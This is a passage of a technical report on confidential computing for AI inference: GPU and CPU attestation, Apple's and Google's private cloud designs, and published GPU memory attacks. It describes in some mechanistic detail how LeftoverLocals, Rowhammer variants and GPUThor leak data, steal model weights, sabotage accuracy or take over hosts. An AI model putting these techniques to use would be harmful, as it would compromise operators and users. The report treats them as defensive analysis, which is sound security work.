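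8. The user's software obtains an attestation document from the virtual machine, checks it, and encrypts the prompt with the public key it contains. The provider forwards the prompt without being able to read it.
9. The loader decrypts the prompt and passes it to the GPU through the bounce buffer. The GPU calculates the answer, encrypts it and sends it back by the same route.
10. The loader encrypts the answer for the user, whose software decrypts it.

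The host relays all messages in this exchange but never has the keys to decrypt them. If the provider decrypts prompts at its own gateway, as in an ordinary secure web connection, it can read them, and only the weights remain confidential.

The random number in step 4 stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The "ready" mark in step 5 is weaker evidence, because a user can set it by hand without attesting the GPU. The key store therefore needs better proof that the GPU passed. It can require both reports, or it can approve only a loader that stops if the GPU check fails.

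An operator also has to withdraw approval from old loaders. If a retired version has a known flaw but still appears in the release policy, an attacker can start it, obtain the key legitimately, and exploit the flaw to read the weights.

### How accelerators came to support this

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator into the protected area. The first attaches a chip without its own security features to the CPU's TEE, and the hardware or hypervisor blocks all other access. The data then cross the host link unencrypted, and they say this approach "is not airtight". The second uses an accelerator with its own TEE, and NVIDIA calls the H100 the first such GPU.

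**Root of trust.** *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) traces the H100's protection through earlier chips. The V100 checked that its firmware was authentic, the T4 also encrypted it, and the Ampere generation added an external chip that could reject withdrawn versions. The H100 moved the root of trust onto the GPU. NVIDIA says it destroys all other copies of the chip's fused private key during manufacture. At each full reset, the GPU generates an attestation key to sign its reports and certifies that key with the fused one.

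In confidential mode, the H100 keeps decrypted data in a part of its memory called the compute protected region and blocks outside access to it. It also disables its debug port and performance counters. A separate developer mode re-enables the counters for software tuning, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

Whether the H100 encrypts its memory is disputed, but NVIDIA's documents indicate that it does not. Nertney writes that the GPU copies data into its internal memory, decrypts it and processes it, and that the encryption engines are on the paths into and out of the GPU. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, so data moving between the two never uses those paths. The same document refers once to keys that encrypt "GPU memories", which may explain some of the confusion.

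NVIDIA's (2025) release notes on the confidential modes of several products provide more evidence. They mention encrypted traffic between GPU and memory only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is external to the GPU, and not for the H100 or B200. The difference makes sense because encryption is most useful where an attacker can reach the wires. Edgeless Systems, which builds confidential-computing software, also describes everything inside the H100 as plaintext.

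The H100 protects transfers to and from the host with AES-GCM, which encrypts each message and adds a tag that reveals any change. Each message also uses a new initialisation vector, a number that makes identical messages look different in transit. Both ends count the messages, so if an attacker records one and sends it again, the count no longer matches and decryption fails.

The model's weights and the user's data are encrypted when they enter or leave the GPU, but Gu and colleagues found bookkeeping data that is not. Nertney's statement that every request entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted is therefore too broad.

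The supply of numbers can also run out in practice. NVIDIA warned in 2025 that this can happen in its Protected PCIe mode and crash an application. Using all 96 bits as a counter would allow about 8 × 10²⁸ messages per key, enough for a billion a second for more than two trillion years, so part of each number is presumably fixed, which leaves a much smaller counter. Changing the key would solve the problem, but that mode did not support it, and the operator had to restart the virtual machine.

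Bounce buffers also add an extra copy to every transfer. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a newer method that avoids this copy. The TDISP protocol lets the virtual machine accept the GPU into its TEE, and circuits at each end of the PCIe link encrypt the traffic. The GPU can then read the virtual machine's memory directly. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the method. In August 2025, NVIDIA's supported mode for the B200 still used bounce buffers.

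**Links between accelerators.** Unlike Hopper, Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The software came later than the chips, and in August 2025 NVIDIA still limited each confidential virtual machine to one B200. A customer in the thread has since reported a working system with eight, and NVIDIA now lists eight for both the B200 and the B300.

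The newest generation is Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that NVIDIA describes as in full production.

| | H100 | B200 and B300 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most GPUs in one protected area | 8 | 8 | 72, according to NVIDIA |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted when eight work together | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| CPU's TEE | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA's own Vera CPU |

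CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA credits the Vera CPU's security features for the rack-scale TEE. If one company makes both the CPU and the GPU, customers no longer have to trust Intel or AMD, but they also lose the separation of having two manufacturers vouch for different parts. The claims about Vera Rubin still rest on NVIDIA's word, so a buyer should ask for attestation evidence from an actual rack.

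### Ascend-CC: no trust in the CPU

NVIDIA's design depends on the CPU's TEE, through which the weights pass in readable form. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) removes the CPU from the trusted components. The team, from Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, built the design on Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator, a neural processing unit (NPU).

The model's owner and the user send their data in encrypted form all the way to the accelerator, and the host merely delivers them. The accelerator then follows a strict order:

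1. It removes the host's access to the memory that holds the encrypted model and prompt.
2. It decrypts them there.
3. It runs the model.
4. It encrypts the answer.
5. It gives the host access to the part of memory that holds the encrypted answer.

If steps 1 and 2 were reversed, the host could copy the weights in the interval between them.

Even with the memory closed, a malicious host could steal the weights through the list of tasks it sends to the accelerator. These are instructions such as "multiply these matrices" or "copy this block to the host", and the host could add one that copies out the weights. Ascend-CC therefore verifies the task list and the programs it calls before the model starts. Thiergart and colleagues listed attestation of task order among possible remedies for the SL5 accelerators, and Ascend-CC shows that a check on tasks can work on at least one existing chip.

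Dhar and colleagues also argue that tenants have little reason to share an accelerator. In their tests, modern language models filled over 90 per cent of the accelerator's 32 GB of memory. Their design therefore serves one tenant at a time, which simplifies isolation. The argument is weaker for small models or for chips with much more memory.

The prototype needed no new hardware or changes to users' PyTorch programs, but the team had to alter the accelerator's firmware, driver and other supporting software. The largest model the team tested had 13 billion parameters. The 140 GB model would need at least five of these chips, so it would also depend on protected links between them. The threat model excluded side channels and denial of service.

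### What the protection costs

Two sets of measurements specify the model, the hardware and the workload. In the table, "short" means 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, and "long" means 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens.

| Source | Hardware | Model | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 with Intel TDX | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters, 8-bit | Short, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 2.0 to 7.5% |
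| NVIDIA | The same | The same | Long, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0 to 3.6% |
| Dhar and colleagues | Ascend 910A | GPT-neo, 125 million parameters | Input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Dhar and colleagues | Ascend 910A | Llama3-ChatQA, 8 billion parameters | Input of about 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |

NVIDIA's figures are for tokens per second on each GPU. Averaged over the seven load levels, the loss is 4.9 per cent for short requests and 2.8 per cent for long ones. Only two of the 14 results reach the 98 per cent of normal performance that NVIDIA cites in its headline. NVIDIA also measured how long users wait for the first token, but its results table does not include that figure.

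The pattern fits NVIDIA's explanation. Encryption adds a small delay each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, so a workload split into many small pieces slows down more than one split into a few large ones. The amount of data matters less during inference, because the weights cross the host link once and a prompt of 8,192 tokens is only about 32 kilobytes of text. The Ascend results show the same effect, with a larger relative performance loss on the smaller model.

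The two systems cannot be ranked from these figures, since the chips, models and software all differ. Each company also tested its own design.

Software explains much of the gap between NVIDIA's results and the 30 to 40 per cent that Asad and Grunseid measured with some stock software. Inference programs often try several versions of a calculation and keep the fastest. Some programs time these trials with a function that NVIDIA did not support in confidential mode in 2025, so they could choose a slower version. NVIDIA tested with software that used a different timer. It also changed some copying so that it did not delay other work, and grouped many small GPU tasks into one.

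### What CENSUS could and could not verify

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (CENSUS, 2025) examined how much of a server a passed attestation check covers. CENSUS, a Greek security company, tested an early-access Google Cloud machine with an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100.

Intel's service for checking the CPU and GPU together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked the two checks itself. Without a link, a dishonest operator could show a valid report from one machine's CPU and another machine's GPU. CENSUS used this procedure:

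1. The client sends a random number to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine creates a certificate and requests a CPU attestation report that contains the random number and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the report, the number and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end uses the same certificate.
5. Over this connection, the virtual machine runs the GPU check and returns the result, which the client verifies with NVIDIA's attestation service.

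The client then knows that the GPU result came from the virtual machine that passed the CPU check. It still has to trust that the software in that machine tested the machine's own GPU, so both checks depend on the CPU measurements.

The procedure worked, but CENSUS could not trace every measurement back to something it could inspect.

| Component | What CENSUS found |
|---|---|
| Intel program that signs the CPU report | Verified: CENSUS rebuilt it from source and obtained the same hash |
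| Operating system image | Partly verified: one register matched the predicted value exactly, but CENSUS did not calculate another in advance |
| Google's firmware for the virtual machine | Hash reproducible with Google's tool, but the source code is not public |
| Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines | Not verifiable: Intel offered no way to rebuild it and compare hashes |
| NVIDIA's GPU driver | Not covered by the GPU's report |

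The TDX module is the most serious item because it enforces the isolation that everything else in the virtual machine depends on. A client can compare the module's hash with the value Intel publishes, but cannot confirm that this value came from any particular source code. The report's field for the module's signer was also empty, which Intel said is normal when Intel signs the module itself.

CENSUS found that the GPU's attestation report covers the firmware the driver loads but not the driver itself, although Nertney includes the driver among the things that GPU attestation checks. A malicious driver could therefore interfere with the session keys while the GPU still reported good firmware. A key store that accepts a GPU report alone would not detect this attack. The fix is to include the driver in the CPU's measurements, for example by having the virtual machine check its whole file system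 at start-up.

Intel can derive the private key used to authenticate each processor's attestation reports, so it could in theory sign a false one. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but it means that the parties must trust Intel's conduct as well as its chips. A client that accepts the result from Intel's online attestation service without checking it must trust that service too. CENSUS advises comparing the result with the original report. A bug that it found in the service during its tests, and reported to Intel, supports this advice.

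CENSUS could not test how the H100 separates tenants, because it could not divide the machine's GPU into instances. The cause could have been Google's configuration, the hardware or the driver. The study covers one cloud service in early 2025, before general release, and some of these problems may since have been fixed.

When CENSUS installed a newer GPU driver than NVIDIA's guide specified, the virtual machine crashed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want operators to install security patches promptly, but an operator of such a system may have to wait until NVIDIA supports the new combination of versions. After the update, the key store has to accept the new measurements and reject the old ones.

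## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: requirements derived from the user's privacy

Confidential inference has to satisfy a model owner, a user and a cloud company, but the requirements for Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) come from the user's privacy alone. PCC handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, when they are too demanding for the device. The asset to protect is the request, which can include emails and other personal data, and the adversaries include Apple's own staff. Apple owned both the model and the servers in the original design, so it did not have to hide the model's weights from another company's cloud.

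Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 post introducing the service, rules out end-to-end encryption because the model has to process the request unencrypted. *PCC* (2024), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, agrees and calls Apple's design exceptional.

### Five requirements and the threats behind them

Apple drew its requirements from everyday accidents in data centres as well as from attacks.

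| Requirement | Threat |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation: use the request only to answer it, and keep nothing afterwards | Personal data stay in a log or on a disk, where staff or intruders find them later |
| Enforceable guarantees: rely on technical limits, and only on components that outsiders can analyse | A load balancer that decrypts traffic records thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault |
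| No privileged runtime access: give staff no way round the protections, even in an emergency | An administrator copies user data during an outage, or a criminal steals the administrator's login |
| Non-targetability: make an attacker compromise the whole system to reach one chosen user | Somebody who controls a few servers steers a particular person's requests to them |
| Verifiable transparency: let researchers inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it | A new version starts logging user data, and nobody outside the company can tell |

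Two of these requirements are unusual. One is that the platform must prove to outsiders that it has the protections Apple requires, whereas ETSI's tables list protections but rarely require such proof. The other, non-targetability, is based on the assumption that some of the hardware protections will fail, and it limits what an attacker gains when they do.

### Keeping nothing and letting nobody in

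The original PCC server, or node, uses Apple chips. Each has a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that holds keys and never releases them. The node starts with secure boot and runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. The node also cannot generate machine code as it runs, which blocks a common way of injecting a program.

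Each time the Secure Enclave restarts, it generates new random keys for the data drive and does not save the old ones, so anything left on the drive becomes unreadable, even to Apple. Between restarts, the deletion of user data depends on software. The inference program deletes each request after answering it, and the node periodically discards the memory areas that handled user data, in case a fault has left some there.

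Apple's claim that PCC nodes delete requests is a weaker guarantee than discarding a key. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that cryptography alone cannot force a node to forget a request it has read. They sent PCC more than 40,000 requests and found that its answers did not depend on earlier requests. This fits Apple's claim but does not prove it, since a server could keep data without using them in its answers.

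To keep staff out of its servers, Apple removed the usual administration tools. A node has no remote shell (a way to type commands from a distance), no debugger and no general-purpose logging. Only predefined log entries and measurements can leave the node, and they first pass through several layers of review. This makes outages harder to diagnose but a stolen administrator's password much less useful. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, adds that the company released the source code of the program that filters outgoing logs, so outsiders can examine one of the most likely routes for an accidental leak.

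### Making one user hard to single out

Apple's threat model includes an attacker who can break some of a node's hardware protections and perhaps read data while the node is processing it, whereas NVIDIA's threat model for protected GPUs excludes attackers with a laboratory. Apple tries to make large-scale tampering expensive and to limit what an attacker gains from small-scale tampering, but it does not claim that the chip would withstand this attacker.

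To guard against large-scale tampering, Apple photographs the server's components at high resolution during manufacture, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple issues a certificate for the node's keys only after this check. Apple has since commissioned an independent audit of this provisioning process. The audit does not cover how servers handle requests once they are in the fleet.

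For small-scale attacks, Apple uses what it calls target diffusion. A request goes through these steps:

1. The device proves to Apple's identity service that it is entitled to use PCC, and receives a long-lived token.
2. Through a relay that another company runs, it exchanges proof of this token for a batch of one-time tokens.
3. It asks the load balancer for nodes. The load balancer does not know who is asking, so it cannot choose compromised nodes for a particular person.
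4. The device checks the nodes' certificates and the measurements of their software.
5. It encrypts the request for the nodes that pass and sends it through the relay with a one-time token. The relay sees the device's internet address but not the request.
6. A gateway checks the one-time token. The node decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and replies.

The tokens have to prove that a user is entitled to the service without revealing who the user is. Apple does this with RSA blind signatures. Let *m* be the number that represents a token, *N* and *e* the server's public key, and *d* its private key. The device picks a random number *r* and sends *m*·*r*^*e* mod *N*, from which the server can learn nothing about *m*. The server signs it by raising it to the power *d*, which gives *m*^*d*·*r*. The device divides by *r* and keeps *m*^*d*, a valid signature on the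 token. When the token comes back later, the server can verify the signature but can't match the token to the device that requested it.

Encrypting each request for only a few nodes limits the damage from a compromised one. If one node in 1,000 is compromised and each device encrypts its request for ten nodes picked at random, the compromised node could decrypt 1 per cent of all requests. A user who sends 100 requests would still have about a 63 per cent chance of exposing at least one. This meets the non-targetability requirement, which is only that an attacker cannot choose in advance whose requests to read.

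### Why the software has to be public

A matching hash identifies the software on a node but doesn't show that the software is harmless. If Apple's engineers accidentally added a line that saves every prompt, a node running the new version would still pass every check.

Apple publishes a log of the measurements of all PCC software. A user's device encrypts its request only for nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple therefore cannot secretly run a modified version on one node, because devices would not send requests to that node unless the version was in the log, where researchers could find it.

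The log is append-only, so Apple can add releases but cannot remove them unnoticed. Such logs usually combine the hashes of all entries into one top-level hash. Changing any old entry changes the top-level hash, so anyone who kept the earlier value can detect the change. Detection works only if everyone sees the same log, since a dishonest operator could show one version to researchers and another to a targeted phone.

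Researchers can download each production release and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Apple published source code for some critical parts of PCC, including the program that checks attestations. In its first list of PCC bounties, Apple offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's code with full permissions.

One limit of this transparency is that a release can go into use before outsiders have seen it. Apple promised to publish each image within 90 days of logging its measurements, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. A device can therefore trust a listed hash before researchers can inspect the software behind it. The log guarantees that researchers can eventually examine the release, which may deter misconduct but does not protect requests sent in the meantime.

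Second, most of the published software is compiled code. Dittmar and colleagues report that Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds and strips out the names that would help a reader navigate the code. Researchers therefore can't rebuild a release from source and compare hashes, the first remedy Pattern Labs and Anthropic proposed for the same problem. They have to reverse-engineer the compiled code, which is slower and makes them more likely to miss something.

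A flaw disclosed in 2026 shows why inspection is necessary. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes CVE-2026-20685, which could have let an attacker write files with full system rights while a node was starting and redirect data about the node's AI work to an outside server. Attestation would not have revealed the flaw, because an affected node could still have been running exactly the software Apple had signed and listed. Apple paid the researcher who found it $150,000.

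### What outside researchers found in the tokens

Dittmar and colleagues also reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published PCC protocol. But when they altered the tokens stored on a Mac, they found that the servers were less strict than Apple's documents or source code suggested.

| Expected behaviour | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| A one-time token works once | The same token worked between two and five times |
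| The server checks that a one-time token came from the accompanying long-lived token | Tokens from two different Macs worked together |
| The node checks the signature on the long-lived token | The node accepted a token with its signature replaced by zeros |

None of these faults lets anyone read a request. An attacker still needs a valid one-time token to use the service, so the main risk is to Apple's ability to control abuse.

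Another finding is that a compromised node could link the requests it receives from the same device. In the standard on which Apple based its one-time tokens, each token contains a random number. Apple's tokens instead contain a hash of the long-lived token and a second value, called a salt. Anyone with the long-lived token, the salt and the one-time token can confirm that they belong together, and so group requests by device. Only the node that processes a request receives all three. They do not include the user's name, but a few linked emails may be enough to identify their author.

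The team reported its findings to Apple before publication. According to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

In *Too Private to Tell*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Ohio State University demonstrated a related attack in which tokens stolen from one device worked on another. They used macOS 26.0, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device*. A thief can use a stolen token to access the service in the victim's place, but not to decrypt the victim's requests. This is difficult to prevent because the simplest defence is to tie each token to a known device, and PCC is designed so that the server does not know which device is calling.

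### The move to Google's data centres

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's servers. Shrivastava's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* recounts Apple and Google's January announcement that the next Apple models would be based on Google's Gemini. On 8 June, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026), Apple said that Google Cloud would also run some PCC workloads, including complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software.

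Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements but replaces nearly all the hardware that met them.

| | Apple's servers | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Apple's own chips | Intel CPUs with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs |
| Hardware root of trust | Apple's Secure Enclave and boot hardware | At least two, from independent vendors, for parts that could leak user data |
| Defence against swapped or altered hardware | Imaging, tamper switch and repeated checks | An append-only ledger of every machine in the PCC fleet |
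| Control of PCC software | Apple | Apple |

In addition to confidential computing, Apple wants the host's software here to be open to inspection and closed to administrators. A TEE is meant to be secure whatever software the host runs, but an attacker who controls the host might use side channels to learn what happens inside the TEE. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who both work at Google Cloud, report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for this purpose.

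The requirement for two roots of trust is new and sensible. If one vendor's signing key leaked, an attacker could forge that vendor's reports but would still need to defeat the other vendor's root of trust. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin design does the opposite, with one manufacturer for both the CPU and GPU. The hardware ledger should also help, because it would not list a genuine chip that somebody bought elsewhere.

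Some of the gaps that CENSUS found on Google Cloud in 2025 may remain. For example, CENSUS could not trace Intel's TDX module to any source code, and an open host stack from Google does not change that. Apple also introduced the protections in stages during a summer preview, so early requests may have had less protection than the five requirements specify.

Apple has since proposed a scale for services like this one. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes four levels, from Level 0, where users rely on the operator's policies, to Level 3, which adds defences against side channels and compromised hardware suppliers. As with RAND's levels, a buyer can ask for a specific one. But Apple's levels are mainly lists of features and don't specify the attacker's budget or team size, and Apple designed the scale around goals it had already set.

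The service is also becoming less strictly stateless. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a much longer contents page for Apple's PCC security guide. One new entry is for an agent that handles conversations and keeps a limited amount of information between requests. This need not break the original promise if the information stays encrypted and is deleted when the conversation ends. But some uses now keep information after the reply, so the requirement now includes a limit on how long the agent can keep it.

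### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced its own service of this kind, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's TPUs for features on Pixel phones, and its promises largely match Apple's:

- **No data kept:** Google says the system discards a user's data after the session.
- **Enforcement:** the phone uses attestation and encryption to connect to a protected environment.
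- **No privileged access:** staff have no shell on the TPU machines.
- **No targeting:** relays run by other companies hide the user's internet address, and anonymous tokens replace the user's identity.
- **Outside inspection:** Google commissioned a review from the security company NCC Group.

A commissioned review covers only the versions the reviewers saw. Apple's commitment to publish every production image gives stronger assurance about later releases, provided that somebody examines them.

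### What the user must still take on trust

The device that checks PCC also runs Apple's software. Apple writes the program that reads the log, decides which certificates to accept, and can change both in an update. Researchers can examine that program, as Dittmar and colleagues did, but an ordinary iPhone owner can't replace it with an independent one. PCC therefore protects users well against a careless or dishonest employee, but much less well against a decision by Apple as a whole to change the rules on both the servers and the device.

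Hiding a user's IP address also depends on the relay company and Apple not sharing what they know with each other. The relay cannot remove a name from the text of an email, so anyone who read a request containing that text might learn who sent it.

Users also have little say over what leaves the device. Dittmar and colleagues found that macOS 15.4 proofread and rewrote text locally but sent it to PCC to be summarized. The system makes this choice without notifying the user and has no setting for local processing only, though devices keep a record that users can check afterwards.

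PCC's guarantees also cover only the data sent to PCC. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) traced the traffic from Apple's AI features and found that Siri sent information such as location, active apps and messaging data to Apple servers outside PCC. Apple has since rebuilt Siri, so the details may have changed, but users still can't tell from the Apple Intelligence name on a feature which servers will receive their data.

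## Shared accelerators: data left in memory and weights changed by induced faults

Unlike Apple's PCC servers, which run only programs that Apple has approved, most cloud GPUs run whatever their customers submit, and several customers may take turns on the same chip. Researchers have shown that one customer can read data another customer's program left behind, and can change data in memory without permission to write there. The attacker needs only an ordinary account that can run programs on the GPU, not physical access to the server.

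### Data left in local memory

Besides its large main memory, a GPU has many small areas of very fast memory, called local memory. Each area serves one group of processing units, and programs use it for values they need repeatedly. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, for example, has 84 areas of 64 KB each, or about 5.5 MB in total.

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that GPUs from several makers did not clear local memory between programs. In the test, one program filled the memory with a known number. A second program, which could belong to a different user, then read the memory without first writing to it. On affected GPUs, it found the number.

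They then attacked a language model with seven billion parameters on the AMD card. Each run of a GPU program leaked about 5.5 MB, the card's entire local memory, for a total of 181 MB per query. The weights of the model's last layer were too large to collect this way, but the input to that layer fit in local memory. The attacker could take this input and repeat the last calculation with a public copy of the weights to read the answer meant for the other user. This version of the attack works only on models whose weights are public, because the attacker needs a copy of the last layer.

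| Vendor | Position on 1 February 2024 |
|---|---|
| AMD | Affected, and still investigating a remedy |
| Apple | Fixed in the A17 and M3 chips and apparently on one older iPad; a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked in January |
| Qualcomm | Firmware fix for some devices; others may still have been affected |
| Imagination | Some GPUs affected, according to Google; fix released in December 2023 |
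| NVIDIA and Arm | Both said their devices were not affected |
| Intel | No reply; tests of two GPUs found no leak |

Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem. CERT/CC, which helped coordinate the disclosure, also records that the tests found no leak on NVIDIA devices.

Until a vendor fixed its products, the only defence was for each GPU program to overwrite its local memory before it ended. Few users could rely on this, because much GPU code is in libraries they never see. A compiler may also delete the overwriting step, since the program never uses the result. The theft leaves almost no trace because GPUs don't log reads of uninitialised memory.

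The hardware or its driver must therefore clear memory so that when a program starts, no memory it can read still holds another tenant's data. This is stricter than requiring a reset to wipe the accelerator, because tenants may take turns on a running GPU for weeks without a reset. The requirement also covers the small memories inside the chip, which a tester who examined only the main memory would miss. ETSI's 2026 isolation provisions do not require wiping either kind of memory.

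Clearing the memory should take little time. Even at one terabyte per second, overwriting 5.5 MB takes less than six microseconds. GPU programs are often very short, so frequent clearing could add up, but the GPU needs to clear the memory only when the next program belongs to someone else.

### How one flipped bit ruins a model

A GPU's main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. If a program reads one row many times in quick succession, neighbouring rows can lose charge until some of their bits flip. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Newer memory chips track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours, but they can track only a limited number of rows at a time, and attackers have learned to exceed that limit.

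Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They flipped eight bits across the four memory banks they tested.

The team then used four of these flips against five image-recognition models that store each weight in 16 bits. Attacker and victim took turns on the GPU, and the attacker arranged for the victim's weights to occupy a cell known to flip. The team made 50 attempts for each pairing of flip and model, each on a different weight, and reported the worst result. The table shows two of the four flips.

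| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in a fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

These models choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. One wrong bit made the models useless, while a different wrong bit had almost no effect.

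The reason is the way computers store fractions. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a number *e*, and ten fraction bits that form a number *f*. Its value is normally

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, *s* and *f* are 0 and *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the fraction bit in the table would change the weight to only about 0.53.

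In the 16-bit format FP16, every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and that includes nearly all the weights in a typical model. Setting the bit to 1 multiplies most of these weights by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. Each layer adds up many products of weights and inputs. With an input of 0.1, the damaged weight contributes about 3,277 to the sum instead of 0.05. This far outweighs the other products, and the error then spreads through the later layers. Many language models instead use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, in which the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

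Only one bit in 16 has this effect, so most random flips would do little harm. But two of the four flips the team tried happened to hit that bit, and eight attempts with one of them were enough to cut the models' accuracy by more than 99 per cent on average. The team did not try the attack on a large language model, so the results do not show how much damage one flip would do to the 140 GB model.

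A signature check at loading would not detect the attack, because the bit flips in the GPU's memory after the operator has verified the 140 GB file and copied it there. The file on the disk still has a valid signature, and the firmware is unchanged, so attestation still passes. Access control does not help either, because the attacker reads only their own memory and never writes to the victim's.

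The accelerator must therefore prevent or detect any unauthorised change to the weights after loading, for as long as the model is running. ETSI's recommended check before inference does not meet this integrity requirement.

### From damaged weights to stolen ones

GPUHammer could damage a model but not read it. The 2026 attacks went further by flipping bits in page tables, which the GPU uses to translate a program's addresses into physical locations in memory. NVIDIA's GPUs store these tables in the same memory as users' data. If a flip changes an entry in the attacker's own table, an address that pointed to the attacker's data may then point to another user's data.

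Two teams independently published attacks of this kind, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in early April. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that both could also take control of the host computer's memory if the IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and it is off by default on many machines.

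A day later, the Toronto group behind GPUHammer published an attack that works with the IOMMU on. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, gained access to the A6000's entire memory and demonstrated several uses for it:

- They copied a language model's weights.
- They stole secret keys from NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography.
- They changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of models from as much as 80 per cent to zero while leaving the weights intact.
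- They took over the host by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver trusts. The IOMMU lets the GPU write to this data because the driver needs it to.

Memory faults therefore matter more to the owner of a secret model. An operator might accept the risk of occasional bad answers, but here an integrity failure also leads to the theft of the weights.

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. ECC stores extra check bits with the data so the hardware can repair small errors. ECC would have stopped GPUBreach, but the Toronto group found two cloud companies that rented out vulnerable cards with it off by default. When the group reported GPUBreach, NVIDIA said it might update its notice, and Google paid a $600 bounty.

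### How GPUThor got past error correction

ECC was an adequate defence while bit flips were rare. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made them common by concentrating the attack on the rows that matter and timing it to avoid the memory's built-in defence. The table compares the attacks on the same model of card with ECC off.

| Attack | Year | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | 16 |
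| GeForge | 2026 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 2026 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 2026 | 758 |
| GPUThor | 2026 | 114,488 |

An A5000 did worse still, with about 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The best attacks on ordinary DDR4 computer memory reach about 550,000.

The A6000 appears to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit in the group or detect, but not correct, two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error in a different place. The hardware then flips a fourth bit, which was correct, and reports the error as corrected.

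With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the A6000 detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect. On this card, each uncorrectable error it detects stops all running programs and forces a reset. The team could cause about one of these an hour, and estimated that repeated resets would make a cloud server unavailable 22.7 per cent of the time. Within 18 hours, the card had flagged itself as eligible for warranty replacement.

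Detection also came too late to prevent a takeover. After the hardware finds an error, GPU programs keep running for up to 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted data. The team used one of these errors to take over a host in under a millisecond with the IOMMU off. With the undetected error, they could do it even with the IOMMU on. The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

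To meet the integrity requirement, the accelerator must therefore also stop a program before it uses data that have failed a check, because an alarm 10 milliseconds later does not protect against an attack that takes 1 millisecond.

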